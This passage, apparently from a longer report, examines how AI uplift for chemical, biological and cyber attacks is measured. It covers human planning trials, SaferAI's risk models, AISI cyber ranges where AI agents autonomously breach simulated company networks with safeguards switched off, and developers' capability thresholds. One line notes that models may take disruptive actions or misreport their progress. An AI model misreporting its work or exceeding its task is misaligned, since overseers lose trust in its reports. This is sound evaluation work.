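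Researchers can't let anyone carry out an attack, so for the most dangerous goals they can compare only plans. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights in which 527 non-experts wrote plans in one of four domains: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear. The study is relevant here because it scored both the parts of a plan and the whole.

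The researchers divided the participants in each domain into three groups:

| Group | First day | Second day |
|---|---|---|
| Crossover | Plans without AI | Revises the same plan with AI |
| Control only | Plans without AI | |
| Treatment only | Plans with AI | |

Gupta and colleagues measure generative uplift, the help AI provides in writing a plan from scratch, by comparing the third group's plans with the first-day plans of the other two. They measure revisionist uplift, the help AI provides in improving an existing plan, by comparing the crossover group's two versions. In at least one domain, the two effects were statistically significant in opposite directions, so a trial that tested only one kind of help could have reached the wrong conclusion about the other.

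Revisionist uplift combines the effect of AI with the effect of a second attempt, because nobody in the study revised a plan without AI. Most people can improve a plan by looking at it again the next day. A fourth group, with two days and no AI, would have separated the two effects.

Experts who didn't know which plans had involved AI rated each element of a plan for accuracy, completeness and chance of success. They also estimated the chance that the whole plan would achieve its aim. At least two technical experts and two specialists in how attackers operate rated each plan, and further reviewers joined when their ratings differed widely.

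Gupta and colleagues defined "material uplift" in advance. The AI-assisted plans had to score higher on at least one measure, by a margin that was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scale, for both new and revised plans. The statistical test became stricter as the number of measures grew, because with 20 measures and an ordinary 5 per cent test, one would be expected to pass by luck.

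This rule is a small tree, with an OR node over the measures and an AND node below each. It can indicate material uplift because a single element improved, even though that may hardly affect the whole plan. If a plan has seven independent elements that each succeed half the time, it works 0.8 per cent of the time, and raising one element to 60 per cent brings this to 0.9 per cent. The rule is therefore a reasonable early warning but a poor estimate of how much more likely anyone is to succeed. The ratings of the whole plan come closer to such an estimate, but they are experts' guesses about plans that nobody carried out.

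The unreleased model improved people's plans enough to meet the standard for material uplift in only one of the four domains. Yet experts rated between 19 and 69 per cent of its instruction, depending on the domain, as equal to that of an expert teacher. Amazon added safeguards before release and reported that the model no longer met the standard when retested.

### System cards in autumn 2026

Developers now publish some human tests in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes three, mostly using a version of the model with its safeguards removed. The card gives no results for a comparison group without AI in any of them, so they show what people achieved with the model but can't measure uplift in the sense used here.

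The most encouraging result for generalists came from an exercise in which five biologists with doctorates each worked with a specialist in using AI. They had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Two of the five teams included an expert on plant disease, and the other three were generalists. The expert teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell their plans from the generalists' plans, and the best generalist team beat one of the expert teams on every measure. Seven of the nine participants who gave an opinion said they could not have done the task without the model. With only five teams, one unusually good biologist could account for much of this result, and the exercise again tested only planning.

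Anthropic also asked some of its STEM Fellows, who have technical training, to attempt a harmful design under supervision. The model contributed a lot to the design, but reviewers rated the plans only marginally feasible because of significant gaps. The fellows reported that they had to draw on their own subject knowledge to ask questions that got useful answers. A complete beginner might therefore have got less from the same model.

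In the third exercise, experts developed scenarios with the model and rated how much it had helped on a scale from 0 to 4. Two chemists gave it a 3, meaning it was comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and another gave it a 0. The biologists' median was 2. This spread makes it hard to use a single expert's rating as a threshold, because the choice of expert could determine whether the model crossed it.

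The comments from these exercises are consistent with the reanalysis of the laboratory trial. The model tended to be too optimistic at first, gave some figures that turned out to be guesses, and readily corrected itself when someone objected. People who knew enough to object caught more of the errors, while those who didn't carried them into their plans. A monitor that records a leaf as complete whenever a model explains a step would score both groups the same. To distinguish them, it would have to check whether the explanation was right and what the person did with it.

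## Nine risk models of AI-assisted cyberattack

In December 2025 the research organisation SaferAI, with co-authors from universities, think tanks and security companies, published estimates of how much damage all attackers with access to an AI system would do in a year, for nine kinds of cyberattack. A trial can show how much the system helps its participants, but not this total. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it.

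The nine risk models cover a whole population of attackers, so their results can't show how far any one person has progressed. But measuring one person's progress would raise the same problem of how to convert an AI system's scores on separate tests into the chance that somebody completes a whole chain of steps.

### From a test score to a damage estimate

The first of the method's six steps is to choose scenarios, each combining an attacker, a target and a type of attack. Standard lists of these give 560 combinations. The team kept those that were realistic, had been common in the past and seemed likely to change with AI, and settled on nine after several rounds with four security experts. The nine range from phishing by hobbyists, who send messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money, to espionage by the most capable states.

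Next, the team breaks each scenario into four factors:

expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

If 100 attackers each make 20 attempts a year, 1 per cent of attempts succeed and each success costs $50,000, the expected damage is $1 million a year.

The chance of success depends on several stages, which Murray and colleagues took from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions under 14 aims. They considered using attack trees but rejected them. A tree has to describe one particular network, so its results may not apply to others. Data on single networks are scarce, and a full tree might need more expert judgements than anyone could collect. Each of their scenarios is close to a single AND node, because the attacker must complete every stage.

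For stages with alternatives below them, the team distinguishes OR, which lets an attacker try every alternative, from CHOICE, which allows only one try. Nora's tree did not specify whether she could try both routes, and this distinction removes that ambiguity.

How finely to divide a stage was a matter of judgement. Murray and colleagues found that narrow questions are easier to answer and to match with tests. But an expert who judges a stage as a whole may allow for routes that nobody has listed, and dividing the stage loses that knowledge. The experiments with pruned car trees, though, give some reason to doubt how much people allow for unlisted routes.

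The third step is to estimate the risk without AI, mostly from data collected before attackers used it widely. A security expert reviewed each of these baselines. To test the review, the team secretly falsified three of the 12 probabilities it sent to one expert, who objected to all three. This suggests the review would catch obvious errors, but the test couldn't reveal mistakes that the expert and the team shared.

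The team then chose two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, from more than 20 to indicate what an AI system can do. Cybench has 40 security puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that reward people for finding them. In late 2025 the best results the team used were 55 per cent on Cybench and 12.5 per cent on BountyBench. The team ranks the tasks by difficulty and describes an AI system by the hardest one it can solve, although systems don't always master tasks in the same order. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, which some of the scenarios depend on.

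In the fifth step, experts judge how each factor would change with the AI system's score. They answer questions such as "If this were the hardest task the AI system could solve, how likely would the attacker be to complete this stage?" For each question, they give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. They then discuss their answers and estimate again. This is a version of the Delphi method, a standard way to collect expert judgement in rounds.

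The team approached 43 security experts, and nine agreed to take part. They assessed one scenario, in which criminals lock a small company's data and demand a ransom. The scenario had ten factors and five levels of AI ability, so the method called for 50 judgements from each expert. According to *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, SaferAI's online summary of the project, this cost $10,000 and took eight weeks. For the other eight scenarios, the team prompted an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five imaginary specialists, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

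Finally, a computer combines the judgements by Monte Carlo simulation, the repeated random sampling that DHS's analysts used on their event trees. This produces a spread of possible damages instead of a single figure.

### What a Bayesian network adds to a tree

The team represents each scenario as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows join uncertain quantities. An arrow from the weather to a sailing trip means that the chance of completing the trip depends on the weather. Each quantity has a table of probabilities for every combination of its parents, the quantities whose arrows point to it. The probability of a complete outcome is

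P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ).

An AND-OR tree is a special case of a Bayesian network. The table for an AND node contains a 1 where all the parents hold and a 0 everywhere else, while the table for an OR node contains a 1 wherever at least one parent holds. In a Bayesian network, an analyst can replace the 1s and 0s with other probabilities, or give a node more than two states, such as "can't steer", "can steer in calm weather" and "can steer in any weather".

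An analyst can also add a shared cause to the network. Suppose the lake is calm on 60 per cent of days. On calm days, Nora's lift works out 40 per cent of the time and the dinghy 60 per cent. On windy days, each works out 10 per cent of the time. Over all days, the chances are 28 per cent for the lift and 40 per cent for the dinghy. Treating them as independent would give Nora a 57 per cent chance of reaching the island. With the weather included, her chance is 76 per cent on calm days and 19 per cent on windy ones, or 53 per cent overall. The shared cause lowers the chance at this OR node because the two routes tend to fail together, but it would raise the chance at an AND node.

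Analysts can also reason backwards through a network, as the safe's owner did after finding it open.

In SaferAI's networks, the benchmark scores are the shared causes, with arrows to the factors they affect. However, Murray and colleagues warn that the tables are too incomplete to calculate the chance of success at one stage given success at another. They didn't need that calculation to estimate total damage, but an observer would need it to judge how likely someone who has completed two steps is to complete a third. The smaller network in which a missing torch changed the owner's beliefs about the safe did allow such calculations.

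### Higher risk in seven of nine scenarios

With the best AI of late 2025, the estimated risk was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest increase was for phishing by hobbyists, but there was no general pattern of AI helping unskilled attackers more than skilled ones, or the reverse. The estimates were considerably higher still for a hypothetical AI system that could solve every task in both benchmarks.

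The two decreases were for state espionage and for ransom attacks on large companies. The simulated experts explained that AI tools of the time could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. Murray and colleagues also found a statistical cause. Suppose that without AI, nine attacks in ten cost $1 million and the tenth costs $41 million, for an average of $5 million. If a simulated expert estimates that attacks with AI cost about $2 million and leaves out the rare, very expensive attack, the average falls to $2 million even though the typical attack costs twice as much. The simulated experts often gave narrower and more even ranges than the baseline, so these decreases are weak evidence that AI made anyone safer.

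No single factor explained the changes across all the scenarios. To compare the factors, the team used Shapley values, a method for dividing a joint result among its contributors. Because the four factors multiply, each one's share reduces to a logarithm. If uᵢ is factor i's value with AI divided by its value without AI, then

share of factor i = log uᵢ / (|log u₁| + … + |log u₄|).

If AI doubled the number of attackers, quadrupled the chance of success and changed nothing else, damage would rise eightfold. One-third of the increase would be credited to the number of attackers and two-thirds to the chance of success. The factor with the largest share varied across the nine scenarios, but it was never the number of attempts per attacker. A test of how well an AI system helps one person complete an attack would therefore miss the part of the estimated increase that comes from more people trying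 or from each success doing more harm.

The team could compare human and simulated experts only on the ransom attack against a small company. Their probabilities were within 6 per cent of each other on average, but for quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulated experts' estimates were up to 70 per cent lower. These gaps compounded, and the increase in total risk could be more than ten times larger when calculated from the human estimates. The simulated experts also sometimes predicted less help from a more capable AI system, which makes no sense when that system can do everything the weaker one can.

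Human experts made mistakes too. One gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently without considering the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. Still, if the simulated experts were equally cautious in the other eight scenarios, the published totals are too low.

Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions, but they think the results can help with relative questions, such as which risks to address first. The NRC took a similar position on the reactor study in 1979. But the error from forgetting rare disasters is largest in the scenarios where they matter most, so it doesn't cancel out when scenarios are compared. A ranking of the nine scenarios could therefore also be wrong.

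### When one AI system improves every step

In its summary, SaferAI calls the independence of all the factors a limiting assumption. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) go further in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, writing that the assumption is "rarely justified" because an AI system that is good at one part of an attack is likely to be good at others. The paper grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, and its authors include several from SaferAI.

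Suppose an attack has three steps, A, B and C, and each succeeds 30 per cent of the time without AI. All three then succeed 2.7 per cent of the time. A new AI system is equally likely to turn out weak, in which case it changes nothing, or strong, in which case it raises every step to 90 per cent. For either system, the steps are independent of one another. An analyst who doesn't know which system it is could calculate the chance of completing all three steps in several ways:

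| How the analyst judges each step | Calculation | Chance of all three | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| On its own | 0.60 × 0.60 × 0.60 | 21.6% | 8 times |
| Given success at the step before | 0.60 × 0.75 × 0.75 | 33.8% | 12.5 times |
| Given success at all earlier steps | 0.60 × 0.75 × 0.84 | 37.8% | 14 times |

The last row is correct. It is the average of 72.9 per cent for the strong system and 2.7 per cent for the weak one. Treating the steps as independent understates the uplift by almost half.

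SaferAI's team asked experts to judge each stage given success at the one before, which is the middle row's method and is better than the top row's. Murray and colleagues argue that this is equivalent to the last row, because an attack fails if any stage fails. The two are equivalent only if success at one stage implies success at all the earlier ones. An expert judging step C will give the right answer if they picture an attacker who has completed both A and B, but an answer that is too low if they think only about B.

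The experts also judged each stage for a given benchmark score. If they could tell from the score whether the AI system was weak or strong, they could answer 30 or 90 per cent respectively, and simply multiplying the stage estimates would be correct. A good benchmark therefore removes much of the problem, but these two benchmarks are rough guides. According to SaferAI's summary, experts complained that some benchmark tasks had little to do with the stage they were judging.

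SaferAI's simulation also accounts for dependence between the estimates each expert gives. Suppose half the experts think the AI system is strong and half think it is weak. A simulation that picks an expert separately for each step gives all three steps their high value in only one run out of eight, and its average is 21.6 per cent. SaferAI's simulation uses the same expert for every factor in a run, so all three steps get their high value in half the runs, and the average is 37.8 per cent. The difference matters even more for thresholds than for averages, because a threshold often concerns the chance of a very bad outcome.

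The number of attacks and the damage from each are harder to handle. Suppose there are either 10 or 100 successful attacks a year, each costing either $1,000 or $10,000, and the two values of each quantity are equally likely. If the quantities are independent, the expected annual damage is 55 × $5,500 = $302,500. If costly attacks attract more attackers, so that the high values occur together, it is $505,000. If costly attacks instead lead victims to improve their defences, so that the high value of one quantity occurs with the low value of the other, it is $100,000. Assuming independence can therefore make the estimate either too low or too high, whereas in the three-step example it made the estimate too low.

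Analysts could correct for this by estimating the correlation between each pair of factors, but n factors have n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Jackson and colleagues point out that five factors have 10 correlations and ten factors have 45. SaferAI considered copulas, mathematical functions that link separate probability distributions, but doubted that experts could estimate the extra numbers well enough to make them worthwhile. Modelling a shared cause takes fewer numbers. In the three-step example, a single node for "weak or strong" accounts for all the correlations. With ten steps, this approach would take 21 probabilities, one for the node and two for each step. However, the analyst has to find the right shared cause, and there may be several, such as the attacker's skill and the quality of the defences. The same difficulty arose with common cause failures in reactors.

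### Missing scenarios, old models and no outcomes to check

Nine scenarios can't cover every cyberattack. Jackson and colleagues conclude that many current methods may in effect give a lower bound on risk, because they leave out whatever nobody modelled. A lower bound can be enough to show that one safeguard is better than another, or that a risk is already unacceptable, but it can't show that an AI system is safe. The bound itself is reliable only if the estimates for the included scenarios aren't too high.

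Modelling one scenario in more depth doesn't solve this, because the analyst learns more about that attack but not about the total. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* also starts from the complaint that few published models explain how AI's cyber abilities might cause harm, and it examines a single type of attack in detail.

The models also go out of date. SaferAI's "state of the art" is an AI system from October 2025, which predates OpenAI's Astra. SaferAI also found that the stage at which attackers most often fail changes as AI improves, so a tree weighted for one generation of AI systems could be misleading about the next. SaferAI's models keep defences fixed, although real defenders use AI too. Workshop participants generally wanted teams to update their models after specific events, such as the appearance of a much more capable AI system or a new kind of attack,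 as well as at fixed intervals.

Nobody has yet checked the nine models against real incidents. SaferAI plans to, but victims often conceal attacks, and estimates of the damage vary widely. Attackers who don't use AI, who are needed as a baseline, will also become harder to find. Models of catastrophic attacks are even harder to test, because their purpose is to prevent the events that would test them. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing parts of a model instead, for example by comparing an expert's estimate for one stage with the result of a trial in which novices attempt it. However, the laboratory trial in biology suggests that success at separate stages may not predict success at the whole task.

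They also recommend building several models with different assumptions and comparing the results. If the damage estimates differ but the same safeguard helps most in every model, a decision-maker may still be able to act. This works only if the models are different enough. Two teams that rely on the same benchmarks and simulated experts could easily agree on a wrong answer, just as DHS's two analyses of bioterrorism could have shared a mistake about what attackers want.

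### Whether to ask about the parts or the total

In the comments on SaferAI's summary, a reader named Fabien questioned the value of dividing the problem at all. Fabien expected better estimates from showing experts the AI system and asking them directly how much damage it would cause. The experts could then account for factors the models leave out, such as attackers rushing into a profitable crime or governments stepping in once the damage became severe.

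SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and cited a textbook that refers to three older studies in which dividing a question improved the answers. It conceded that these studies might not apply to its own models, and that errors in combining the parts might cancel the benefit. Its stronger argument was that explicit numbers show where experts disagree. Suppose two experts both expect $10 million of damage, one from 100 attacks at $100,000 each and the other from ten at $1 million each. If asked only for the total, they would appear to agree, although their disagreement affects whether to spend money on stopping attacks or on limiting the damage from each.

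Fabien answered that experts who agree on every part but not on the total must disagree about how the parts fit together. In that case, the method "hides the massive uncertainty in an organizer-chosen model". This is a fair objection to treating agreement on the parts as agreement on the risk. One test, which SaferAI says it would like to run, is to ask the same experts about both the parts and the total. A large gap between the total calculated from the parts and the one estimated directly would suggest that the model lacks something the experts consider important, though it wouldn't show which total was right.

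### A network that ends in a threshold

SaferAI uses Bayesian networks to model one scenario at a time and expresses the result as a sum of money. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, propose using them instead to combine evidence about AI systems, attackers and defences and estimate the probability that risk has reached a level such as "high" or "intolerable". They consider fault trees too static for this purpose because analysts need to update the estimates as evidence arrives.

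They illustrate the idea with phishing, listing possible nodes, such as the number of attacks and the strength of countermeasures, and the kinds of evidence that could inform each one. An analyst could then vary the nodes to find which change would bring the risk closest to the threshold, and set earlier warning levels for that node.

A network can combine opinions with data. An analyst can treat an expert's estimate as if it came from a certain number of observations. Suppose an expert thinks a filter stops 80 per cent of fraudulent messages, and the analyst gives this opinion the weight of ten messages, eight stopped and two missed. If the filter then stops 18 out of 30 in a test, the combined estimate is 26 out of 40, or 65 per cent.

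A Bayesian network can require a large number of probabilities. A yes-or-no node with ten yes-or-no parents needs a table with 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rows, unless the analyst assumes a simpler rule such as AND or OR. The arrows in a standard network can't form a loop, so it can't directly represent attackers and defenders responding to each other. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that there may not be enough data to fill in a complex network. They suggest checking, among other things, whether important variables are missing and whether the network would have predicted later incidents.

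They also accept that statistics can't settle what level of risk is intolerable. Even after people agree on a level, a rule for acting on it must account for how much evidence supports the estimate. Suppose a company must act once the chance that a safeguard fails reaches 25 per cent, and the current estimate is 20 per cent. If that estimate has the weight of ten observations, a single new failure raises it to 27 per cent and the company must act, whereas an estimate with the weight of 1,000 observations would reach the threshold only after 67 failures in a row.

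## AI agents on a 32-step cyber range

SaferAI's experts estimated how often an attacker using AI would complete each stage of an attack. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) instead runs AI agents on simulated company networks and counts the steps they complete. One of these networks, The Last Ones, has a route of 32 steps in a fixed order, which corresponds to a single sequential AND node in an attack tree. Ray and Poolsapassit proposed a similar count for human insiders but never tested it. AISI has published counts for about a dozen AI models.

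### The simulated network

A cyber range is a practice network for attackers. AISI's earlier tests were mostly capture-the-flag challenges, short puzzles in which a model exploits a weakness to retrieve a hidden "flag". Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that these puzzles were too simple and unrealistic for testing advanced models and represented defenders' monitoring poorly.

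The Last Ones has about 20 computers in four subnetworks. According to The Decoder, the agent starts without login details and has to reach a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each attempt has a budget, usually 100 million tokens (the short pieces of text a model reads and writes).

The agent works without help, but AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* explains that the range has no active defenders and no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. The agent also starts with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to gain.

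### From under two steps to 22

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) collected results from several reports because they want to use the range as a threshold for AI companies. The table gives their figures, except for the Claude Mythos Preview completions, which come from AISI's April report.

| Model | Released | Average steps, out of 32 | Attempts that finished |
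|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |

The early rows are not quite comparable with the later ones. GPT-4o had only 10 million tokens per attempt, and 10 of Opus 4.5's 15 attempts also stopped at 10 million.

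Anterola and colleagues list 6 completions out of 10 for Mythos Preview beside an average of 22 steps, but the two numbers come from different versions of the model, so they shouldn't be paired in a comparison with GPT-5.5. The version that averaged 22 steps finished three times. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the 6 out of 10 for a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the model.

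An average of 22 steps also seems inconsistent with six completions in ten attempts. Ten attempts at that average total 220 steps. Six completions would account for 192 of them, so the other four attempts would have averaged 7 steps, well short of what Opus 4.5 usually managed. With three completions, the other seven attempts would have averaged about 18 steps, which is much more plausible. In its later report, AISI also gave GPT-5.5 three completions out of ten, so there is little sign that the two April models differed on either measure.

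### Equal averages, different completion rates

Two agents could still have the same average and very different completion rates. An average of 22 over ten attempts is compatible with any number of completions from none to six. Here are three invented agents:

| Agent | What happened in ten attempts | Average steps | Finished | Finished, of those that completed step 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | All ten stopped after step 22 | 22 | 0 | 0 of 10 |
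| B | Two finished, four stopped after step 20 and four after step 19 | 22 | 2 | 2 of 2 |
| C | Six finished and four stopped after step 7 | 22 | 6 | 6 of 6 |

Let Sᵢ be the chance that an agent completes at least i steps. Then

average number of steps = S₁ + S₂ + … + S₃₂, and chance of finishing = S₃₂.

The chance of finishing is only one of the 32 numbers that make up the average. The other 31 can change a great deal without affecting the chance of finishing, as long as none falls below it.

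How the difficulty is spread across the steps matters most. An agent with a 97.6 per cent chance of completing each step, given success so far, averages 22 steps and finishes all 32 in 46 per cent of attempts. A second agent that can fail only at the 21st step, which it completes one time in six, also averages 22 steps but finishes in only 17 per cent of attempts. Helping the second agent with any other step would change neither figure. Raising its chance at the 21st step to one in two would increase its finishing rate to 50 per cent, but its average only from 22 to 26 steps.

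Real agents seem to get stuck at particular steps. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, while Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps. Comparing the two models at step 10 would have given no reason to expect this difference.

AISI could not tell from the record whether a stalled agent lacked the skill for the next step or was unable to keep a long plan going. Tests of separate skills don't settle this. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on AISI's short cyber tasks, but only matched the older Opus 4.5 on the range. AISI treats the range result as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks. Still, one would expect this gap if sustaining a long attack is a separate ability that no leaf in a tree of technical steps would represent.

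On a fixed route, an agent that stalls also gets no credit for later steps it could have done, so its step count can be much lower than the number of steps it could complete if it started each one separately. AISI has a second range, Cooling Tower, which is meant to test attacks on industrial equipment. In April, Mythos Preview failed to finish it, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at the industrial part. Similarly, if the boathouse is locked, Nora scores nothing for rigging, launching or steering, however well she can do them. The laboratory trial in biology avoided this problem by letting people attempt each task on its own, but they didn't have to join the tasks together.

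Completion rates also don't measure differences in how models behave. In a post on reading the logs of such tests, AISI researchers point out that models with similar average pass rates can differ in this way. For example, one may be more likely to take disruptive actions or misreport its progress.

### Ten attempts and 100 million tokens

Ten attempts are too few to estimate the completion rate precisely. Anterola and colleagues calculate that 2 completions out of 10 are compatible with a true rate from about 3 to 56 per cent. If the true rate were at the low end of that range, 2 or more completions would occur only about one time in 40, as would 2 or fewer if it were at the high end. By the same method, 3 out of 10 gives a range from 7 to 65 per cent, and 6 out of 10 gives 26 to 88 per cent.

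Even if one agent finished 2 out of 10 attempts and another finished 6 out of 10, that would be weak evidence of a real difference. If two equally good agents finish eight of their 20 combined attempts, chance alone will produce a gap of four or more about one time in six.

The best argument for counting steps is that every attempt adds information to the average, even if it fails, whereas a completion rate stays at zero until an attempt succeeds. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 both had a completion rate of zero, but their averages of 11 and 16 steps showed that the models were getting further. Most of the rise from 1.7 steps to 22 came before the first completion.

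Both measures depend on the token budget. AISI reported in *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) that no model it tested had finished The Last Ones on a budget of less than 30 million tokens. A test capped at 10 million tokens would therefore have recorded no completions, even for models that could finish with a larger budget. Anterola and colleagues report that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 per cent, with no sign of levelling off. AISI treats a score that is still rising when the tokens run out as a lower bound on the model's capability.

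An attacker could pay for more tokens. AISI estimated that a 100-million-token attempt costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2. An attacker could also try again. If an agent finishes 20 per cent of the time and its attempts are independent, it has a 67 per cent chance of finishing at least once in five attempts. That figure is probably too high for a real network, because an agent may fail repeatedly at the same step for the same reason, and a defender may notice the first attempt and respond. The range has no defender, so tests on it don't measure how far a failed attempt would set an attacker back.

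### Models released since April

In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the Chinese model Kimi K3. CAISI (2026) reported that the most capable US models now averaged 28.5 steps, and that the best completion rates were 6 and 7 out of 10. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps and finished once, while GLM-5.2 averaged 11. The range therefore still separated strong models from weaker ones, although the strongest were on average only 3.5 steps short of finishing.

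Kimi K3's single completion shows why the two measures are useful for different purposes. Its other nine attempts must have ended at about step 15 on average, so a typical attempt got less than halfway. But one success was enough for CAISI to conclude that the model could attack a small, weakly defended company network by itself, if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. One completion matters more than nine early stops when assessing whether an agent can reach a goal, but an estimate of how often it will succeed has to include all ten attempts.

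AISI has since built harder ranges. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from the hardest one, which has stronger security controls than The Last Ones. GPT-6.2 Astra completed the range in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra completed it in 11, and an infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth attempt, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol did not complete the range in any attempt.

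A model that finishes Zero Energy every time would presumably finish The Last Ones nearly every time, so the 32-step range probably no longer separates the leading models. Zero Energy can't rank the two Astra models either, because neither failed an attempt. Even a model that succeeds in 12 out of 12 attempts could have a true success rate as low as 74 per cent, but without any failures to study, AISI couldn't learn from these attempts where either model struggles.

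The result is a limited guide to real attacks. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, that no security team was watching, and that an error in the setup gave the model a head start. The fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50.

### A route laid out in advance

AISI's designers deliberately included a complete attack route in The Last Ones. They also set a single entry point so that every model faces the same test. Anterola and colleagues model entry to a real network as an OR node, but an agent's score on The Last Ones doesn't show how well it would find another way in.

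The number of steps an agent completes on the range could understate or overstate its ability to attack a real network. An agent that stalls after 22 steps might have found a way around the obstacle in a real network. Or the real network might have no complete route to the target, in which case completing 22 steps would not achieve the attack's goal.

Zero Energy has no planted route, and AISI found that the Astra models identified attack paths its designers had not intended. The lack of a planted route makes the range a better test of whether an agent can find its own route, but it also makes progress harder to express as a fraction. AISI can count steps out of 32 on The Last Ones because it chose the steps. When agents choose their own routes, one may need 15 steps and another 40, and designers can't tell how much of a route remains if they didn't foresee it. Ray and Poolsapassit's score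 also depended on the route each burglar took.

An observer deciding when to intervene needs to know the chance that an agent that has completed step k will finish, which is S₃₂ / Sₖ. In the invented table, attempts that complete step 22 never finish for agent A and always finish for agents B and C. The agent that completes each step 97.6 per cent of the time has a 78 per cent chance of finishing from that point. AISI could estimate these chances for a particular model on The Last Ones by recording where many attempts end. The estimates would apply only to that model version, network and budget, and the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview shows how quickly they can go out of date.

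## Capability thresholds in company policies and law

A capability threshold is an advance decision about which test results require a developer to act. Without one, an AI agent can complete a cyber range with no consequence for its developer. Most leading developers publish thresholds. A 2025 METR review cited by Anterola and colleagues found them in nine of twelve company safety policies. California and the European Union now require developers to set thresholds, but let them decide most of the details.

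### The thresholds of three companies

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July 2026, and a page Anthropic (2026) updated on 2 December still lists it as current. OpenAI's thresholds date from April 2025 but may not last, because OpenAI was rewriting its policy in August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The Google DeepMind wording in the table dates from September 2025.

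| Policy and level | Biological risk | Cyber risk | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significant help for people with basic technical training; or, for novel weapons, a substitute for scarce top experts | No threshold | Capability |
| OpenAI, High | Meaningful help for novices with known threats | Removes bottlenecks that keep attackers from operating at scale | Capability |
| OpenAI, Critical | Lets experts develop a novel threat, or does the whole job without people | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack, without human help | Capability |
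| Google DeepMind | Help for actors with low or medium resources that adds severe expected harm | Help with high-impact attacks that adds severe expected harm | Expected harm |

Anterola and colleagues think that OpenAI's High level and Google DeepMind's threshold for cyber risk describe roughly the same harm. But they note that a model could cross OpenAI's without crossing Google DeepMind's. For example, a model might automate attacks on company networks while defenders improve quickly enough to prevent most of the damage.

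Under Anthropic's policy, a model's capability determines when a developer must act, and risk determines whether the developer has done enough. Once a model can significantly help people with basic training, the developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic recommends this standard to the whole industry and expects to meet it, but doesn't guarantee that it will. It does commit to publishing a report every three to six months on the risk that remains after its safeguards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its argument about misaligned AI on eight claims, one of which is that the company's threat modelling is sufficient. That claim raises the same difficulty as a claim that an attack tree contains every route.

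None of these thresholds is defined by the number or share of prerequisites a model supplies. OpenAI's thresholds for cyber risk each join two capabilities with the word "or", so each could be drawn as an OR node with two leaves. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons comes closest to measuring coverage. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could complete a whole project with the model in place of a rare specialist. In an attack tree, the team would have every leaf except one, and the model would cross the threshold by supplying that leaf. A model that instead helped with most of the other work would have higher coverage but still be below the threshold.

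The thresholds also compare a model's help with different baselines. OpenAI's High level for biology uses the tools available in 2021. For its novel weapons threshold, Anthropic suggests a world with only the best AI models of 2023, and Google DeepMind's cyber threshold uses a world without generative AI. A fixed baseline matters because small gains accumulate from one model to the next. Suppose Nora rigs the sail correctly 10 per cent of the time without AI, and each new chatbot raises her success rate by a fifth. No single release gives her much uplift over its predecessor, but after ten releases she succeeds 62 per cent of the time.

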